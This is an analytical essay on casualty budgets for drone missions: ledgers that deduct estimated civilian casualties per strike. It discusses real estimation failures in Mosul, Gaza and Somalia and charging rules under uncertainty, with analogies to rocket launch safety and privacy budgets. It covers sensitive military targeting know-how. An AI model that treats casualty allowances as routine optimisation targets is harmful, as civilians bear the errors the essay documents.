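For a budget of 200, the figures might be 120 available, 10 in transit between drones, 6 reserved, 12 uncertain, 46 spent and 6 written off. Zhu and Wang tested their rules with programs that work through many possible sequences of events, and by crashing the software at difficult moments. When they deliberately put the premature refund back in, the tests detected it. Their guarantee depends on strong assumptions, including that every action passes through the checkpoint and that the stored records survive a crash.

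A casualty budget is harder to correct afterward than a money budget. Khan's software reserved roughly four to six times the real cost of a request under its default settings, but it could return the excess once the provider reported the bill. After an air strike, an assessment may take weeks, and often nobody makes one. The simplest rule is that the casualties reserved for a strike stay deducted from the budget once the weapon is released, even if it lands in an empty field.

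A correct count of this kind limits the sum of the charges, so its usefulness depends on how accurate the charges are. *CASEL* (2026), which applies a similar ledger to risky actions by AI agents, proves that if each charge is at least as large as the harm expected from that action, given the information available at the time, then the expected total harm stays within the budget. The proof does not apply if some charges are too low, and even when it does apply, an unlucky mission can kill more people than the budget allows.

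### A drone that stops answering

Suppose drone C takes its share of 10, reports one strike with a charge of 6, and then goes silent. Based on that report, it has 4 left. Balegas and colleagues treat the share of an unreachable data center as temporarily unavailable, and if the center never comes back, the others can recover its share from their own records. But headquarters can't safely reuse C's 4, because C may have made another strike after its last report.

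Once the token expires, C's checker should permit no more strikes, provided its clock is right. But expiry doesn't show that C made no strikes in its last hours, and Zhu and Wang likewise refuse to treat an expired permission as proof that nothing happened. Headquarters should count the 4 as used unless it recovers the drone's records or finds the wreck with its missiles still attached.

An enemy who shoots down a drone before its first strike may therefore also remove 10 from the mission's budget. Smaller shares would reduce that loss but block more strikes. Short-lived tokens involve a similar trade-off. Prakash prefers tokens that last less than an hour, because a stolen one soon becomes useless and nobody has to circulate lists of canceled tokens, but a drone expected to be out of contact for a day could not work with an hour-long token.

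If C regains contact, headquarters should collect its signed strike records before giving it more budget. This fits Oktenli's general rule that a weapon should lose permissions immediately and regain them slowly, since an enemy can briefly let a signal through its jamming when that suits it.

### Two strikes on one building

The ledger also needs a definition of one strike, which the public counts from the Iran campaign lacked. Suppose drone A requests permission to hit an apartment block that the enemy uses as a headquarters, doesn't receive the reply and sends the request again. Both messages contain the same strike number, so the ledger should repeat its answer and deduct nothing more. If A later fires a second missile at the block, that is a new strike, with a new number and another deduction. The number must therefore identify the attack rather than the building, because otherwise the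 ledger would make only one deduction for all the missiles fired at that building.

When two missiles arrive together, however, charging 6 for each may count the same six residents twice. Zhu and Wang allow a group of actions to count as one if they all go through together and one reservation covers their complete charge. The military equivalent would be one strike number and one estimate for the pair. That estimate might be more than 6, because two explosions can reach more of the building than one, but it would probably be less than 12 if both threatened the same rooms.

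The token would have to state how close together the two releases must be, or the mission software could count a week of attacks on one block as a single strike. Two drones out of contact with each other could not share a reservation. Each would deduct 6 from its own share of the budget, so the mission would use up 12 for the same six people.

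## How estimates compare with the deaths that followed

Even a carefully kept ledger records only forecast deaths, and no public record compares the casualty estimates for a large number of strikes with the deaths that followed. The evidence comes from a few closely studied strikes, a door-to-door survey in Iraq, soldiers' accounts of a model used in Gaza, and rival counts of the dead. Most of it suggests that the worst errors come from not knowing who or what is inside a building, and far less often from miscalculating the bomb's effect.

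### Two snipers in Mosul

At 8:24 a.m. on March 17, 2017, the US-led coalition against ISIS dropped one bomb on a house in the al Jadidah district of Mosul. Two ISIS snipers on the second floor were firing at Iraqi soldiers. The bomb killed both of them and set off explosives that ISIS had stored in the house. The building collapsed, killing 101 civilians on the lower floors and four more next door.

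Isler (2017), the Air Force general who investigated the strike, found in *Executive Summary of the Investigation of the Alleged Civilian Casualty Incident* that the staff had tried to limit the damage by choosing a bomb with 192 pounds of explosive and a delayed fuze. They expected its effects to stay on the second floor. Engineers later calculated that the bomb alone should have damaged no more than 16 to 20 percent of the building. The explosives at the back of the house weighed more than four times as much as the bomb's charge.

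The officer who approved the strike did not know about the explosives or the civilians. Iraqi troops had held their position for three days and watched the house continuously. They had seen ISIS fighters force families out of their homes, so the district seemed to be emptying. But a well-known neighbor had invited the displaced families to shelter in the house, and nobody in the coalition saw them go in.

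Isler gives no casualty estimate for the strike. An officer who thought the house held only two snipers would presumably have expected no civilian casualties, so a checker would have deducted little or nothing from a budget of 200. The actual deaths would have used up more than half of it. The strike was the sixth of 81 weapon engagements in support of the Iraqi troops that day, and the 75 that followed would have gone ahead with the budget recorded as almost unused.

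The main problem here was that the officer did not know about the families. The US method also excludes secondary explosions, but the expected number of civilian casualties would still have been zero if the officer had known only about the explosives. If the officer had known about the families, the estimate would have been well above zero even without the explosives, and the staff would probably have looked for another way to deal with two snipers.

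The investigation concluded that the officer could not have predicted the result and that the strike was lawful. That may be right, since proportionality depends on what an attacker could expect. But people want a casualty budget to limit how many civilians die, including in ways no one could have foreseen, as these 105 may have.

A method for estimating civilian deaths could be right about nearly every strike and still be badly wrong about the total, because a single strike can account for a large share of the deaths. The 105 civilian deaths from one air strike in Mosul added more than a quarter to the official toll for almost three years of bombing in Iraq and Syria, according to the figures in Pulse's *US probe finds more than 100 civilians killed in Mosul air strike*.

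### Counting people by their phones

Unlike the coalition staff's error in Mosul, which concerned one house, the model that Israeli officers routinely relied on in Gaza could be wrong about any house in the territory. Seventeen soldiers and officials described the model to the New York Times for the investigation that also revealed the daily limit of 500 endangered civilians.

Officers could make better estimates than the model. They sometimes hacked a target's phone to hear who was nearby, or traced the phones of a building's known residents, which could take more than an hour. But early in the war they often had no time for this because they were pursuing so many low-ranking militants.

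The military divided Gaza into 620 sectors, most of them the size of a few city blocks. It used signals from cell towers to estimate how many phones were working in each sector, compared phone and Wi-Fi use with prewar levels, and inferred what share of the residents remained. Officers then typically assumed that each building had emptied at the same rate as its surroundings. In simplified form, the estimated number of people in a building is

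$$\hat{n} = R \times \frac{P_{\text{now}}}{P_{\text{before}}},$$

where $R$ is the number of prewar residents and $P$ is the level of phone use in the sector. If a building had 16 residents and phone use has fallen to a quarter of its old level, the model gives 4.

The Malaka family's house in Zeitoun, on the edge of Gaza City, had 16 residents before the war. The Israeli military hit it on November 16, 2023, and said it was trying to destroy a tunnel. Most of the neighborhood had left, and the Times concluded that the model would have estimated only a handful of people in the house. But dozens of relatives had moved in, and 52 people were on the bottom two floors. Two surviving brothers counted at least 42 dead.

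People in a war often crowd together, and the model did not account for this. Suppose ten houses each had 16 residents, and 52 of those 160 people stay and all move into one house. The model would estimate 5.2 people in each house. The total of 52 would be correct, but the estimate would be too low for the occupied house and too high for the nine empty ones.

Errors like these would not cancel out when a budget adds estimates together, because the strikes that happen would tend to be those with estimates that are too low. Officers looking for a militant at home pick a house where somebody seems to be living, and in this example the only such house is the one with 52 people in it. The errors would cancel out if the military bombed all ten houses or picked houses at random.

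Other faults could push many estimates down at once. Power cuts and network failures take phones offline even when their owners have not left. Phone service failed across Gaza several hours before the strike on the Malaka house, so even tracking the residents' own phones might have suggested that nobody was there. Cell tower signals can also place a phone in the wrong neighborhood, which makes one sector look emptier and another look fuller.

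Estimates also went out of date. Eight officers said that hours often passed between assessing the risk to civilians and carrying out the strike. In mid-November 2023 the air force tried to kill a money changer connected to Palestinian Islamic Jihad, seven hours after officers had last checked where he was and who was with him. He had already left, and the strike killed two women.

From that November, senior officers in the US Joint Special Operations Command repeatedly warned their Israeli counterparts that the model was producing catastrophically imprecise assessments, according to two US military officials. Israeli Air Force analysts urged colleagues to use drones to check for civilians, but little or nothing changed for at least several weeks. In its statement to the Times, the Israeli military did not address questions about the model. It rarely tried to count the dead in its own reviews,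 so the officers who used the model had almost no way to find out how wrong it was.

### Under 1 percent or one in five

The US method relies on closer study of each target, and its defenders report much better results. In *The U.S. Practice of Collateral Damage Estimation and Mitigation*, a study based on public documents and field interviews, law professor McNeal found that less than 1 percent of pre-planned operations that followed the method caused collateral damage.

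*The Uncounted* (Khan and Gopal, 2017) found that one in five of the 103 air strikes it covered in northern Iraq had killed civilians. The coalition's own data gave a rate of one in 157, or 89 of more than 14,000 strikes in Iraq. The two journalists examined every strike they could identify from the period of ISIS control in three areas: the centers of two towns, Shura and Qaiyara, and a crowded neighborhood of eastern Mosul. They visited every site, interviewed witnesses, dug through rubble for bomb fragments and signs of ISIS, compared satellite images from before and after, and checked each death with local officials.

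Iraqi aircraft had carried out some of the 103 strikes, so the journalists asked US Air Force analysts to compare the sites with the coalition's log. The analysts judged 30 of the strikes to be probable coalition strikes because the log listed one within 50 meters. Six of those 30, again one in five, had killed a total of at least 21 civilians. If the 30 were a random sample, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 10 to 37 percent, and even the low end is about 15 times the official rate.

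The sample was not random, but its possible biases would mostly produce an undercount. The journalists told Airwars in *Counting the Uncounted* (2017) that they had left out western Mosul, where the fighting was deadliest, and all strikes after a December 2016 rule change that let more commanders call in aircraft. The coalition also had unusually good informants in the region, and families of ISIS members, who may have lost children, had fled or were in camps. Lieutenant General Stephen Townsend, a former coalition commander, argued that outside critics often rely on scant information from questionable sources. This objection is reasonable for counts made from abroad, but much less so for a survey that visited every site.

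Part of the gap comes from what each study covered. McNeal's figure is only for pre-planned operations that went through the full method. *Guest Post* distinguishes these from close air support, in which aircraft help troops who are already fighting. Khan and Gopal included every kind of air strike. McNeal was also writing about the period of the NATO force in Afghanistan, when the president or the defense secretary had to approve any pre-planned strike there expected to cause even one civilian casualty.

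How each study learned of the deaths probably matters more. A strike counts as harmless in military records if nobody reports harm, and the coalition did not routinely send investigators to the places it had bombed. It had acknowledged none of the 21 deaths from the 30 probable coalition strikes. McNeal's result may therefore accurately summarize the harm the military knew about.

Neither study had the casualty estimates for individual strikes, so neither measured estimation error directly. Deaths alone don't show that an estimate was wrong, since a strike that killed three people may have been expected to kill three. But Khan and Gopal looked for the reason behind each deadly strike, and they found an ISIS target close by in about a third of them and could find none nearby in about half.

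### The wrong house and the wrong school

One such strike hit the home of Basim Razzo, an account manager in Mosul, in September 2015. It killed his wife and daughter, and a second strike next door killed his brother and nephew. The coalition had planned the attack against what it believed was an ISIS headquarters. Its source had apparently passed on old information and confused the houses with a government compound beside them, which ISIS had once briefly occupied.

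A drone had filmed the property for a total of 95 minutes over three days. The footage showed no weapons and, in the investigators' words, "no overtly nefarious activity". It also showed no women or children outdoors, which the coalition took as support for its view. But women in the city rarely went out under ISIS, and most of the filming took place in the afternoon heat. The investigation still concluded that the targeting process "remains sound".

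The coalition mistook the Razzo family's home for an ISIS headquarters. Casualty estimates cover civilians near the target, and people inside a headquarters are counted as the enemy, so better blast calculations would not have helped the family. Afterward the coalition listed the four dead as ISIS members and posted a video of the strike online, presenting it as a success.

McNeal reports that failed identification caused 70 percent of the cases in which collateral damage occurred, and weapon malfunctions caused 22 percent. Commanders had foreseen the harm and consciously decided that the military advantage outweighed it in only 8 percent of cases. Those cases would count against a casualty budget, but many of the others might not. The real share of misidentification may be higher than 70 percent, because a strike on the wrong house is recorded as correct if nobody investigates it.

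Officers reportedly mistook the girls' school in Minab for a military base, and the strike on it appears to be the same error on a larger scale. The casualty estimate is not public, but if it was low, neither a cap of 20 per strike nor a budget would have prevented the strike.

A budget could address this only if the amount deducted for each target reflected the chance that the target is wrong. Suppose a building would hold 150 civilians if the identification were mistaken, and the chance of a mistake is 2 percent. The expected number of civilians at risk from that mistake is 3, though the standard method might give an estimate of 0. Calculating this for every target would require a record of how often identifications fail, and the gap between the official rate and the rate found on the ground suggests that the coalition had no such record.

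### Maven in Somalia

Better target recognition should in principle reduce these mistakes, and supporters of military AI often make this argument. Airwars tested it against the early record of Maven in a study published on November 18, 2026. Shabibi (2026), in *Maven's dawn*, starts from the journalist Katrina Manson's finding that Maven's image-recognition models reached a base in Somalia in December 2017. The study compares the two years before that date with the two years after. The first, second and fourth rows below come from Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026), which summarizes its figures, and the third is a simple division:

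| Measure | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed (minimum) | 25 | 79 |
| Minimum killed per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes with reported civilian harm | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |

Most of the additional deaths came from the increase in the number of strikes. At the earlier average number of deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 people. So about 35 of the 54 additional deaths came from there being more strikes, and about 19 came from strikes being deadlier. A budget for the whole campaign might have limited the deaths from additional strikes, which a cap on each strike would not have done.

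The evidence that strikes became deadlier is weaker, because one in seven of the 64 strikes is only about nine. Chance could easily produce a difference of this size between the two periods.

Other changes also make it impossible to isolate Maven's effect. President Trump declared part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities" in 2017, before Maven arrived. The administration loosened the near-certainty standard that had applied there and let lower-ranking commanders approve strikes. The Pentagon does not disclose which strikes used AI, and Shabibi writes that establishing its role in a large enough sample is "nigh impossible".

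The death counts are uncertain. The Intercept's *New Data Shows the U.S. Military Is Severely Undercounting Civilian Casualties* (2020) reported an Airwars range of 71 to 139 civilians killed in Somalia since 2007. The new study gives a minimum of 104 for just four of those years, so Airwars has evidently revised its figures upward. According to an analysis on Hiiraan Online, a Somali news site, Airwars' data can mislead people about trends in US strikes if they ignore how it is collected.

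The study concludes only that it found no evidence that Maven reduced harm. That is fair, but it doesn't show that AI made targeting worse, and it applies to models from 2017, which were far weaker than those of 2026. According to Manson, the first generation detected objects correctly less than 30 percent of the time in unfamiliar terrain. A Palantir spokesperson told Airwars and The Intercept that Maven's technology is critical to protecting civilians in war, but the reply, as Bot Mutiny quotes it, contains no figures.

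### Correcting the balance after a strike

If estimates are often wrong, a ledger could be designed to correct them later. If an inquiry finds that a strike with a charge of $c$ caused $d$ casualties, the ledger would deduct a further $d - c$, or return $c - d$ if $d$ is smaller. For the house in Mosul, which had a charge of 0 and 105 deaths, it would deduct 105 for the deaths, plus the number of people injured.

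The correction would depend on post-strike assessment, the inquiry after an attack into what was hit and who was killed or injured. In the campaign against ISIS, this usually began with aircrews and analysts checking video of the strike for a car that drove into view just before impact, or for civilians in the aftermath. Any such sign led to an internal assessment. When an allegation came from outside, staff first tried to match it to a strike in their log. They rejected most of these, usually because they had logged no strike nearby or the report was too vague about the time and place.

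The coalition's strike log was not always reliable. An Air Force captain told Khan and Gopal that the military had "100 percent accountability" for where its weapons landed. The nearest strike in the log was 600 meters from Qaiyara's water plant, but the coalition's video showed a direct hit on the plant. When the journalists asked about a similar discrepancy involving a bridge, a spokesman said the coalition had hit several targets within an hour and logged only one of them.

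*U.S. Department of Defense Civilian Casualty Policies and Procedures* (McNerney, Tarini and colleagues, 2022), a RAND study that Congress required, concluded that civilian harm is inherently hard to detect in air campaigns, especially inside buildings. It cites a Joint Staff review in which outside reports accounted for 58 percent of the civilian casualties the Pentagon identified from 2015 to 2017. A ledger that counted only casualties the military detected itself would have missed more than half of even the official total. The study also found that the military demanded stronger evidence before calling a report credible than its stated standard required.

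Even a successful inquiry may finish too late to affect the mission. Isler signed the Mosul findings 52 days after the strike, but the token in the earlier example expires after 30 days. In the Razzo case, an internal assessment found the allegation credible about 40 days after the strike, but the coalition left the deaths out of its public tally for more than a year because of what a spokesman called "an administrative oversight". *CIVCAS Cell Initial Assessment* (2022), a US military file on an Airwars allegation about the Mosul house, shows that staff opened the file six months after the strike. AI could probably shorten some of these delays by searching local news, social media and satellite images within hours, but it could not count people buried under a house.

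The ledger would also need to know whose count to use:

| Strikes | Official count of civilians killed | Independent count | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| House in Mosul, March 17, 2017 | 105 | 230 to 520 | Isler; U.S. military |
| 30 probable coalition strikes, northern Iraq | 0 | At least 21 | Airwars; Khan and Gopal |
| Coalition strikes in Iraq, 2014 to late 2017 | 466 | Up to 3,000 | Khan and Gopal |
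| Battle of Deir Ezzor, Syria | About 3 percent of the independent minimum | At least 695 | Airwars |
| Somalia, 2007 to early 2020 | 2 | 71 to 139 | The Intercept |

Multiplying the official count by a fixed number would not correct it, because the gap between official and independent counts varies from place to place. According to Airwars, the United States had conceded about 3 percent of the lowest estimate for Deir Ezzor but more than a third of the deaths alleged in the battle of Mosul. The independent counts are also imprecise. Airwars estimates that US strikes killed between 22,679 and 48,308 civilians in the two decades after September 11, 2001. The RAND study recommends that the military use ranges too, but a checker has to compare estimated casualties with a single number, the amount left in the budget.

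The latest official figures have the same problems. In August 2026 the Pentagon reported that US operations had killed 153 civilians and injured 243 in 2025. A casualty budget also counts the injured, so the correct deduction would be 396. Airwars' *The U.S. accepts killing more than 140 civilians in just two strikes* (2026) traced more than 140 of the deaths to two attacks in Yemen. That leaves at most about a dozen deaths for all the other US operations in the Pentagon's report.

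Critics doubt that so few civilians were harmed in the rest of the year. Hunke, Karlshoej-Pedersen and Zahn write in *2025 Civilian Casualties Report Reveals U.S. Civilian Protection Gaps* (2026) that the military has not accounted for dozens of victims. CBS News notes in *U.S. military operations killed 153 civilians last year, Pentagon says* (2026) that the total excludes everyone killed in air strikes on boats in the Caribbean and the Pacific. Any correction to a budget would therefore depend on which operations the military includes, whom it regards as a civilian, and how carefully it looks for casualties.

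Outsiders can no longer compare the two kinds of count for new strikes in Somalia. DeCamp reports in *US Announces Two More Airstrikes in Somalia* (2026) that US Africa Command has acknowledged 106 air strikes there in 2026, but stopped sharing casualty estimates and assessments of civilian harm in 2025.

Refunds would be riskier than extra deductions. If the ledger had returned the charge whenever the military had not confirmed any casualties, it would have returned every charge for the 30 probable coalition strikes in northern Iraq, although at least 21 civilians died in them. Under that rule, a mission would get more of its budget back when its strikes were investigated less. As with a strike that may have been called off, the ledger should return a charge only on positive proof, in this case that no civilians were harmed, which might require a visit to the site.

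Extra deductions can also push the balance below zero, which the checker's own rule never does. If 60 remains and an inquiry adds 105 to the charge for an earlier strike, the balance falls to −45. The budget has failed as a limit on that mission, and the checker can only refuse further strikes that carry a charge.

The ledger's records might be more useful for later missions. Each entry would give the place, time, weapon and estimate for one release, so investigators would not have to guess which aircraft had hit a house or what its planners had expected. If investigators visited a random sample of the sites, including those where nobody had alleged harm, they could measure how far the estimates fell short and for which kinds of target. Garlasco said he had never seen the Pentagon make this comparison.

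## How much to charge when the estimate is uncertain

Until investigators have built such a record, the issuer has to choose a charging rule without knowing how wrong the estimates are. In the missions described so far, the charge for each strike equaled its casualty estimate. But an estimate of 6 can mean that staff are nearly sure of 6 casualties, or that they think very few are likely but can't rule out a disaster.

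Suppose the budget is 30 civilian casualties and the mission plans five strikes, each on a building that looks like a weapons workshop. A strike will cause 3 civilian casualties if staff are right about who is inside, but 63 if displaced families are sheltering in the cellar. Staff put the chance of that at 5 percent for each building, and the chances are independent.

### The average, a percentile and the worst cases

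The most obvious rule charges the expected number of casualties, which is the average of the possible results, weighted by their chances:

$$0.95 \times 3 + 0.05 \times 63 = 6.$$

At an average of 6 casualties each, five such strikes use up the budget exactly, although no single strike can cause exactly 6. The chance that all five go as hoped is $0.95^5$, or about 77 percent, and the total is then 15, half the budget. In the other 23 percent of cases, at least one strike goes badly and the total is at least 75, two and a half times the budget. Casualties would average about 30 per mission only over many missions.

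A major advantage of expected numbers is that they add up correctly even when strikes depend on each other. If all five targets were based on a single report that might be false, the strikes would all go well or all go badly, with a 5 percent chance of 315 casualties, but the expected total would still be 30.

To use this rule, staff have to know the chance of the rare bad case, which is probably the number they know least about. At a 5 percent chance, the bad case accounts for more than half of the charge (0.05 × 63 = 3.15). If the true chance were 10 percent, the charge should be 9. To be 95 percent confident that the chance is below 5 percent, investigators would have to examine 59 similar strikes and find no bad case among them.

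Refunds undermine the rule even when the post-strike assessment is perfect, because the rule overcharges strikes that go well to cover the ones that go badly. Suppose the ledger replaces each charge of 6 with the true number of casualties before the next strike. Every strike that goes well then returns 3 to the balance, so the mission can make up to nine strikes instead of five. The chance that one goes badly rises to 37 percent, and the expected total casualties to about 44.

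An issuer who wants more caution might charge a high percentile, such as the 90th, which is the smallest number with at least a 90 percent chance that the result is no higher. Here it is 3, because the result is exactly 3 in 95 percent of cases. This halves the charge, despite the issuer's aim of being more cautious, so the checker would now allow ten strikes, with an expected total of 60 and a 40 percent chance that at least one goes badly.

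A percentile is easier to estimate than an average, since staff only need to know that the chance of a bad result is below 10 percent. But the 90th-percentile charge stays at 3 whether the cellar holds 60 people or 600. A small change in the chosen percentile can also raise the charge sharply, since the 95th percentile is 3 and the 96th is 63. And adding the percentiles for separate strikes doesn't give the percentile for their total. Five charges of 3 come to 15, but the 90th percentile of the total for five strikes is 75.

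Charging the average of the worst cases, called expected shortfall in finance, takes the size of a disaster into account. The worst 5 percent of results average 63, so with a balance of 30 the checker refuses every strike. The issuer can loosen the rule by averaging over more cases. The worst 20 percent average 18, which allows one strike, and the worst 50 percent average 9, which allows three. Adding these charges across strikes is safe, but it charges more than necessary when the strikes are independent. Five charges of 63 make 315, while the worst 5 percent of totals for the five strikes average about 104.

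This rule requires good information about disasters, which are rare. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025), a benchmark for military decisions by language models, set a figure for each of several kinds of civilian target by averaging the three deadliest events identified in a conflict database for 2015 to 2024. For hospitals, the three events killed 60, 100 and 471 civilians, an average of 210. Without the deadliest event the average would be 80, so a dispute over one death toll could change the charge by a factor of more than two.

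### A limit on the chance of going over

The issuer could instead limit the probability that the mission's actual civilian casualties exceed 30. If the limit is 10 percent, two strikes are allowed, because the chance that at least one goes badly is 9.75 percent. A third strike would raise that chance to 14 percent.

| Charging rule | Charge per strike | Strikes allowed | Chance that the real total exceeds 30 |
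|---|---|---|---|
| Expected number | 6 | 5 | 23% |
| 90th percentile | 3 | 10 | 40% |
| Average of the worst 5 percent | 63 | 0 | 0% |
| At most a 10 percent chance of exceeding 30 | No fixed charge | 2 | 9.75% |

A limit on this probability is probably closest to what people imagine when they hear that a mission has a budget of 30. But it doesn't account for how far the total goes over, so 31 casualties and 3,000 count the same. To calculate the probability exactly, staff also need to know how the results of different strikes depend on each other.

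Robotics engineers have a way around the second difficulty. Ono and Williams (2008), in *Efficient Motion Planning Algorithm for Stochastic Dynamic Systems*, planned routes for an unmanned submarine that maps the seafloor. Traveling closer to the bottom improves the map but raises the risk of a crash. The operator wants to limit the chance of losing the submarine over the whole mission, which is harder to calculate than the chance of a crash at one moment.

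The method relies on the union bound, a rule of probability. The chance that at least one of several things goes wrong is never more than the sum of their separate chances. If the operator accepts a 5 percent risk over 20 steps, the planner can allow each step 0.25 percent. A route that keeps every step within that allowance meets the overall limit.

An even split wastes risk on steps where the submarine is in deep water anyway. Ono and Williams compare the problem to a racing driver who leaves a narrow margin at a corner, where cutting close saves time, and a wide one on the straight. Their algorithm starts with equal shares, then moves risk from steps that don't need it to steps where the safety margin constrains the route. *Iterative Risk Allocation*, a second paper from that year, treats risk as a limited resource to distribute where it brings the most benefit.

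A casualty budget could use the same idea with two balances, one for casualties and one for risk. Let $X_i$ be the real number of casualties from strike $i$, $s_i$ the number charged for it, and $\delta_i$ the chance that $X_i$ is higher than $s_i$. The real total can exceed the sum of the charges only if at least one strike exceeds its own charge, so

$$P\left(\sum_i X_i > \sum_i s_i\right) \le \sum_i \delta_i.$$

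Each strike in the example would take 3 from the casualty balance and 5 percentage points from the risk balance. If the issuer allows 10 points of risk, the checker stops the mission after two strikes, with 24 casualties left in the budget. This fixes the percentile rule because the token now also records the chance that each charge of 3 is too low.

The union bound holds however the strikes depend on each other, but it can overstate the risk. For five independent strikes it gives 25 percent when the true figure is 23. The gap is larger when failures tend to happen together. *Iterative Decomposition of Joint Chance Constraints in OPF* (2020) tries to reduce this gap for electricity grids. If all five strikes relied on one report that might be false, the true chance of going over would be 5 percent, but the total would be 315 if that happened.

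An issuer could reserve more of the risk budget for a missile launcher than for a workshop, but someone would again have to judge what each target is worth. If targets are found during the mission, the software would have to divide the budget as the mission proceeds. *Stochastic Model Predictive Control with Online Risk Allocation and Feedback Gain Selection* (2026) develops this kind of continuous reallocation for control systems. The software must not return risk to the budget when a strike harms no civilians, because the mission could then continue until a strike did harm them.

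### When every estimate is wrong in the same way

All four rules depend on the numbers that staff enter, and many of those numbers come from the same source. Suppose the density table in the US method gives half the true number of people, so each strike in the example causes either 6 or 126 casualties. The expected number is then 12 per strike, but the ledger charges 6. Five strikes use up the budget of 30, while the expected total is 60 casualties.

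Making more strikes does not correct this. Independent surprises partly cancel out, because the typical deviation of the total grows only with the square root of the number of strikes. With a correct table, the standard deviation for one strike is about 13.1, so for $n$ strikes the typical deviation as a share of the expected total is

$$\frac{13.1\sqrt{n}}{6n} \approx \frac{2.2}{\sqrt{n}}.$$

For five strikes this is almost 100 percent, and for 500 it is about 10 percent. After 500 strikes the ledger would show 3,000 casualties, and if the table were correct, the real total would probably be within a few hundred of that. With the halved table, the real total would be about 6,000. Having so many strikes would only make it more certain that the real total was double the recorded one.

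A limit on probability can fail even more abruptly. Suppose the issuer accepts a 30 percent chance of exceeding 30 casualties. The software calculates a 26 percent chance for six strikes and permits them. But if each strike causes at least 6 casualties, six strikes cause at least 36, and the mission is certain to exceed 30.

Population maps can greatly undercount civilians in rural areas. *Global gridded population datasets systematically underrepresent rural population* compared several widely used maps with the number of people resettled for more than 300 dam projects. Every map undercounted rural residents, the best by 53 percent and the worst by 85 percent. To correct for this, a charge based on the best map would need to be about twice as high, and one based on the worst almost seven times as high. Averaging the maps would not help much, because they are all too low.

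The military's density tables are separate from these maps and could be more or less accurate. Newer census data might not correct the maps' errors. *How accurate are WorldPop-Global-Unconstrained gridded population data at the cell-level?* tested one of the maps on a simulated population in Namibia and found limited evidence that old or inaccurate census data caused most of its errors. It concluded that figures for a single neighborhood would likely be wrong.

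The natural remedy is to multiply every estimate before charging it. If investigators visited a random sample of strike sites and found that real casualties averaged between 1.5 and 2.5 times the estimates, the token could charge 2.5 times each estimate. The multiplier would have to come from strikes like those the mission will make, since one measured in villages may be wrong for apartment blocks.

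### How launch rules limit expected casualties

US rules for rocket launches show what a limit on expected casualties requires. eCFR's *§ 450.101 Safety criteria*, from the government's online edition of federal regulations, allows a launch only if expected casualties among the general public are no more than $1 \times 10^{-4}$, an average of one casualty in 10,000 launches. The risk to any one member of the public must also be no more than one in a million. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) enforces the rule, and FAA (2026) announced in March that all licensing would now take place under the regulations that contain it.

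The limit applies to each launch separately, so it works like a per-strike cap rather than a budget. It also deals with accidents, whereas a strike can harm civilians even when everything goes to plan. At the limit, 300,000 launches would produce an expected total of 30 casualties.

Regulators do not rely on the average alone, because a low average can hide a disaster that is merely unlikely. FAA's *High Consequence Event Protection* (2024) explains a further measure, the number of casualties expected if a particular failure happens:

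$$E[C \mid \text{failure}] = \frac{E_C(\text{failure})}{P(\text{failure})}.$$

Here $E_C(\text{failure})$ is the failure's contribution to the overall expected number, and $P(\text{failure})$ is its probability. In the strike example, the families in the cellar contribute 3.15 to the expected number, and 3.15 divided by 0.05 is 63. For a launch, the limit is $1 \times 10^{-3}$ for any reasonably foreseeable kind of failure. An operator who can't meet it must be able to abort the flight or have a sufficient record of reliability.

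A token could cap the casualties that would follow from the most plausible mistake, as well as the charge itself. This may be the most useful idea a casualty budget could borrow. With a cap of 20, the checker would refuse all five strikes whether the chance of families in the cellar was 5 percent or 1 percent. Staff would have to name the mistake and estimate who would be there if they had made it. The drawback is that a strict cap would rule out most strikes in a crowded city, where almost any building might be full of families.

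The FAA also describes a "risk profile", a graph of the chance of $N$ or more casualties for every value of $N$. For one strike in the example, the chance is 100 percent for $N$ up to 3 and 5 percent for $N$ from 4 to 63. The area under the graph is the expected number of casualties, $3 + 60 \times 0.05 = 6$. An issuer who saw the graph would notice the 5 percent chance of 63 casualties, which can't be seen from the expected number alone.

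The regulations require the operator's method to give results that match, or are more cautious than, those from past mishaps, tests or other valid benchmarks. The estimated chance that a rocket fails must account for every previous flight of that vehicle, and the FAA's *Advisory Circular No. 450.131-1, Probability of Failure* (2025) proposed further guidance on how to calculate it. Population data must reflect where people are at different times and what kinds of buildings they are in. The FAA also counts injuries from fires and tank explosions that falling debris sets off, while the US method for strikes excludes secondary explosions. After each flight, the operator must compare the data with the assumptions and resolve any mismatch before the vehicle flies again.

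Some error remains even with these supports. Larson and Wilde explain in *Treatment of Uncertainty in Flight Safety Analysis* (2021) that uncertainties about a rocket's path and how it breaks up tend to average out somewhat in the expected casualty count. They say the most important remaining uncertainty may be the failure probability. An error in that probability scales the expected casualty count up or down, much as a wrong density table would.

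Larson and Wilde also separate what nobody can know from what somebody could find out before the launch. Operators sometimes survey a beach near the launch site at the last minute because the number of people on it affects the result. By this standard, if staff see a 5 percent chance that families are in a cellar and an hour of observation could settle the question, they should look first and charge only for any doubt that remains.

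### How a privacy budget proves its charges

Differential privacy, a method for publishing statistics about people without exposing any individual, charges many actions against a single budget. Software adds random noise to the answer to each query, so that the answer is almost as likely with or without any one person's record. A number called $\varepsilon$ (epsilon) limits how much the probabilities can differ, and a smaller $\varepsilon$ means more noise and more privacy. Slides from NIST, the US standards agency, describe $\varepsilon$ as an upper bound on potential privacy harm and show that the bounds for two releases add up. With a total budget of 1 and a charge of 0.1 per query, an analyst can make ten queries.

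*Privacy Odometers and Filters* (Rogers, Roth and colleagues, 2016) studies analysts who choose each query, and its privacy charge, after seeing the earlier answers. Adding up the charges still gives a valid limit on the total privacy loss. When there are many queries, another formula can give a much lower limit. For 10,000 queries with an $\varepsilon$ of 0.001 each, addition gives 10, while this formula gives about 1.05 if the analyst accepts a one-in-a-million chance that the limit fails. But the formula assumes that the number of queries and their charges are fixed in advance. The paper shows that the formula can fail when the analyst chooses them along the way, and derives a new stopping rule for that case.

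Mission software that picks its next target after seeing the results of the last one is in the same position as the analyst. The privacy result is a reason not to apply a formula for a fixed plan to one that changes. A designer who discounts the charges for a long mission, assuming that good and bad strikes will average out, could make this mistake. Simply adding up the charges is safer, provided that staff calculate each one from what they know at the time.

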